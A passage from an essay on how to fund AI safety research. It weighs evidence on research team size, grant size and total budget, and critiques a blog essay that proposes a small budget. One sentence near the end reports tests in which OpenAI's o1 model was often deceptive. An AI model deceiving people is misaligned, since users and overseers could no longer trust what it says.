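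Some of a leader's apparent contribution is also credit for other people's work. The papers averaged 9.3 authors, more than the average group had members, and leaders were first or last author on only about half of their papers. If two leaders write a paper together, the study can count it once for each. The pattern was nearly the same when Cook and colleagues counted only papers on which the leader was first or last author, so shared credit probably does not explain all of it.

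They also report diminishing returns for citations, but that claim is weaker than it looks. They measured average citations per paper, which nobody would expect to double when a group doubles. Papers from larger groups averaged slightly more citations.

#### Team size and organisation size again

*Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, found evidence that appears to contradict the case for small groups. Of 42 studies that reached a single overall conclusion, 15 found that larger units were more productive for their size and only nine found that they were less so. But the studies measured different kinds of unit, and separating them changes the picture:

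| Unit studied | Larger is more productive for its size | Larger is less productive | Constant | Best in the middle, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual group leader | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Research team | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Department | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| University or institute | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the evidence in favour of size comes from whole universities and institutes. For research teams, the findings for and against size are equal in number. This count is crude because it gives careful and poor studies the same weight, and the studies all come from biomedicine and related subjects. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if large organisations save money on buildings, equipment and administration while their teams gain nothing from growing. It supports putting several small teams under one employer, which saved the cost of 4.5 researchers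 in the $12 million example.

Teams can also be too small. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, a study of centres of excellence, summarises earlier work as suggesting a threshold of around five to eight members, with no conclusive evidence that groups gain from growing further. Researchers usually inferred those groups from co-authorship, so the numbers are rough. The twelve independent teams in the example would have 4.5 researchers each after paying for administration, just below the threshold. If the threshold is real and applies to AI safety, the funder should support ten or eleven teams instead.

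The American evidence on an upper limit is weaker. A former director at the National Institutes of Health reported that laboratories' output stopped rising, or fell, once their grants passed roughly $700,000 to $750,000 a year. Cook and colleagues point out that he gave no statistical evidence for a peak. His figures may show only that extra money makes less difference to a well-funded laboratory, so a safety funder should not treat $750,000 as a ceiling.

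### Applying this to AI safety grants

AI safety funders have been most explicit about the spread of agendas. In 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a list of 21 research areas. Such a list encourages people to work on different problems, but it does not determine how the money is divided. A funder could name 21 areas and spend most of the budget on two of them, or make 21 equal grants to people who all rely on the same assumption.

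Making more grants also takes more of the funder's time, as Ajeya Cotra pointed out about new organisations. Suppose a grant-maker needs two weeks to assess each new team and can spend 40 weeks a year on assessments. If half of the 20 teams assessed deserve funding and each costs $1 million, the grant-maker can responsibly spend $10 million a year, but could spend several times as much by supporting a few large organisations. A funder with too few staff may therefore favour large grants even if it believes small teams do better research.

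Hiring another grant-maker may be the cheapest solution. A salary of $200,000 a year would be 2 percent of the $10 million that the new person could distribute. A funder can also give one grant to an organisation that hosts several teams and let it choose the teams, although they would then depend on its judgement.

The studies of Canadian and British scientists support a moderate preference for more grants over larger ones, provided that each grant can pay for a viable team and a capable leader is available. This evidence is about papers and citations, so the preference should carry less weight for projects such as testing a company's newest model, where a small team without access or computing power might produce nothing useful.

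### Whether the total should be large

Research on team and grant size takes the total budget as given. *Improving disruptive research in the EU* (2026) compares whole research systems, so it bears more directly on how large that total should be. It argues that when a system doubles in size, it produces twice as many papers at every citation level, and its most-cited papers receive more citations than before. On this account, a country that wants more outstanding papers can fund more research of every kind, because the same system produces both outstanding and ordinary papers.

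The paper uses "disruptive" to mean highly cited, so it does not contradict the finding that larger fields produce a lower share of disruptive papers. It also does not treat size alone as enough. Singapore and the programme funded by the European Research Council published similar numbers of papers on graphene, but Singapore had six with 200 to 315 citations and the European programme had one. A larger budget amplifies a research system's existing strengths and weaknesses. It is uncertain whether AI safety would scale in the same way, because it is much smaller than a national research system and has fewer people ready to lead new teams.

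Some critics want a small budget for reasons unrelated to how research scales. *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, an essay on the blog Strange Cosmos, proposes spending "no more than low millions to start with". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The author considers dangerous AGI highly unlikely within the next decade, while many people in AI safety think it is more likely than not to arrive in that time and will probably grow out of today's language models. The author regards the evidence for these beliefs as very thin and objects to funding projects that assume they are true.

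The essay instead proposes paying academics and other researchers with relevant credentials to study the danger from the beginning. They would ask what kind of technology might lead to AGI, whether anyone can predict when it will arrive, and whether such a system would have goals unlike ours. They would publish in peer-reviewed journals, and nobody would have to share the field's beliefs to get a grant. If evidence of danger accumulated, funding would rise.

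Evidence about team size cannot resolve this objection. At $200,000 per researcher, $2 million a year would pay for ten people, or two teams of five. The 604 technical researchers on McAleese's 2025 list would cost about $121 million a year at the same rate, and they could also work in teams of five. Someone who accepted the small-teams finding could support either budget. The disagreement is about how likely the danger is and whether research done now can reduce it.

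The author's main argument for waiting is that knowledge makes precautions far more effective. People in the 1890s who feared that a future bomb might destroy a city by accident could have done almost nothing about it, because nobody knew how such a bomb would work. By the 1940s, scientists could design specific safeguards. If nobody knows how AGI will work, a dollar spent on safety may achieve much more in a few decades than today.

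The comparison is persuasive only if today's systems reveal little about future ones. Researchers in the 1890s had no early version of the bomb to examine, whereas safety researchers can experiment on widely used models. The essay lists what its author considers all the important evidence for the field's views, including forecasts, surveys, benchmark scores and investment, but it omits tests of model behavior, such as those in which OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive. These tests show that some of the relevant research can begin without assuming that AGI is near or that it would kill anyone, though they don't establish either claim.

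Waiting also carries a risk the essay does not discuss, because a field cannot grow as quickly as a budget. By 80,000 Hours' count, the field took about eight years to grow from a few dozen people to over a thousand. If funders kept it at ten people until the evidence was clear, and it then grew at a similar pace, most of a decade could pass before it reached its present size. That delay would not matter if AGI were 50 years away, but it could be very harmful if the evidence became clear only five years before the danger arrived.

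The essay's criticism of how the field chooses its projects is more convincing than the budget it proposes. A funder can want some grantees who doubt the field's beliefs without accepting the essay's view of the risk. In the $12 million example, two of the twelve teams could be academics assigned to test the other ten teams' assumptions. These two teams would cost $2 million, about as much as the essay's entire proposed budget.
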